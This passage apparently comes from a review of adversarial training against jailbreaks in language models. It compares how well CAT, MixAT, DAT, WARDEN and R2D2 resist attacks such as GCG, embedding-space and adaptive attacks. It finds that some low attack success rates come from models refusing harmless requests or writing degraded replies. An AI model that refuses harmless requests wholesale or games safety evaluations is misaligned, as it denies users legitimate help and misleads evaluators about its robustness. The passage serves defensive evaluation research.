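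For the ten-step models, they ran an embedding-space attack without a size limit. It drove the loss on the harmful reply to almost zero on every model, and they concluded that obfuscated gradients were not a problem. This shows that the gradients can guide a search when the attack has no size limit, but not that ten steps find the worst change inside the small region used in training. Some of the networks that Boenisch and colleagues studied had masked gradients even though an unlimited attack always succeeded.

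Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. A collapsed model would not follow this trend, but a sample that small can't be expected to include one.

A collapse may be less likely here than in image training, because these methods fine-tune a pretrained model and most of them take at least ten attack steps. It is still possible with DAT, for example, which puts practically no limit on the size of the change and stops the attack after 20 or 40 steps. A model could lower its training loss by making those steps less effective, and running the same attack for several hundred steps would test for that. Training curves can't replace this test, because Pan's image classifier collapsed with hardly any change in its training loss. The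 curves that Zhang and colleagues published, in which the loss falls with occasional spikes, therefore don't rule out a collapse.

### Robustness through refusal

A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too much. R2D2 seemed to avoid this at first. *HarmBench* reported that R2D2 beat Koala 13B and came close to Mistral 7B on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, and concluded that adversarial training need not harm performance.

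Xhonneux and colleagues then wrote 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like those in HarmBench. Undefended Zephyr answered all of them and the CAT version nearly all, but R2D2 answered only 42.5%. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, so R2D2 had partly learned to refuse commands regardless of their content. Tests that phrase their questions in other ways, such as MT-Bench, would not reveal this.

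Many standard benchmarks also miss the problem because evaluators usually run multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without the chat template. Chat models normally receive each message inside this template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Without it, R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, about the same as undefended Zephyr. *MixAT* reports that with the template, R2D2 fell to 47.8% and Zephyr only to 55.6%. Measuring safety with the template and usefulness without it therefore tests the model under different conditions and can hide this loss of usefulness.

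XSTest includes 250 harmless requests that test for excessive refusal. Undefended Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, compared with 33.6% after training with R2D2, 50.8% with CAT and 74.0% with MixAT. Undefended Llama 3 answered 98.0%, but only 40.0% after training with MixAT, so some of the robustness it gained may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

But models that refuse more are not always more robust. R2D2 refused two-thirds of the harmless requests and was still easy to break. Three MixAT models trained with different random seeds had the same any-attack score of 12.5%, although they answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of the XSTest requests. A developer could therefore train several models and keep the one that refuses least.

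XSTest scores from different papers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues report 66% for undefended Llama 3, while *MixAT* reports 98%. For the released MixAT model trained with some GCG, the two papers' scores are nearly the same (45.6% and 47.6%). The same defense therefore appears to lower the score by about 20 points in one paper and 50 in the other, probably because the two groups scored replies differently.

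WARDEN lowered ASR, but it sometimes made models refuse too many harmless requests. With λ recomputed at every step, it cut CAPO's average ASR on Zephyr from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model went from answering 97.5% of the 40 harmless requests to answering 47.5%. On Mistral, ASR fell by more than half and the model still answered 95% of the harmless requests. A version of WARDEN that learns λ gradually reached 0% ASR on Llama 3 with CAT, but the model answered only 65% of them.

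The fairest comparison between two methods is at equal levels of refusal. Hu and colleagues varied the strength of training and plotted resistance to inpainting against XSTest answers. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at comparable levels of refusal, which is better evidence than a single low ASR. A developer can also adjust a finished model by scaling its LoRA matrices. In *MixAT*, larger scales lowered the ASR, but scales above the trained strength made the models refuse far too often.

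### Robustness through poor replies

A model that answers every request badly would pass a refusal test. It would also get a low ASR, because a garbled or useless reply rarely counts as harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues had to read the replies to their in-context attack themselves, because some were so unlike human text that they made the judge unreliable.

The paper on in-context learning theory measured quality by having a language model compare each reply with one from an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won, adjusted for the length of the replies:

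| Model | Undefended | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |

On Mistral, CAT lowered the GCG attack's average success rate from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the model became much worse at ordinary tasks. Some of the drop in attack success may simply reflect worse writing.

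Multiple-choice tests can miss damage of this kind because they only require the model to prefer the right option. In the WARDEN experiments, CAT lowered the MMLU score of an earlier version of Mistral by less than one point. The two papers used different training settings for CAT, so the damage may have been milder in the WARDEN experiments, but the MMLU result alone isn't enough to tell. Testing usefulness requires generating full replies to ordinary requests with the chat template and comparing them with the undefended model's replies.

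### Which checks the developers ran

All five evaluations used text attacks, but they differed in what else they tested:

| Method | Text attacks besides plain requests | Stronger embedding-space attack | Transferred attacks | Any-attack score | Attack tailored to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT and CAPO | 5 | Yes, without a size limit | No | No | No |
| MixAT | 8 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
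| DAT | 4 | No | Prompts from a diffusion model | Yes | No |
| ER-CAT | 6 | No | No | No | No |
| WARDEN | 3 | No | No | No | No |

One of the five attacks on CAT and CAPO, called "simple adaptive", succeeded on every request against undefended Phi-3 and on none against the CAT and CAPO versions. However, Xhonneux and colleagues ran it with its published settings and did not adapt it to their defense.

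CAT always defends against one particular harmful reply per request and stays close to the request's original wording. An attacker who knows this could tailor an attack by starting from very different wording and aiming for a reply that opens differently. Limbach and colleagues came closest to testing such an attack with IHO, which they trained directly against a Llama 3 model that had undergone continuous adversarial training. IHO succeeded on far more requests than GCG did.
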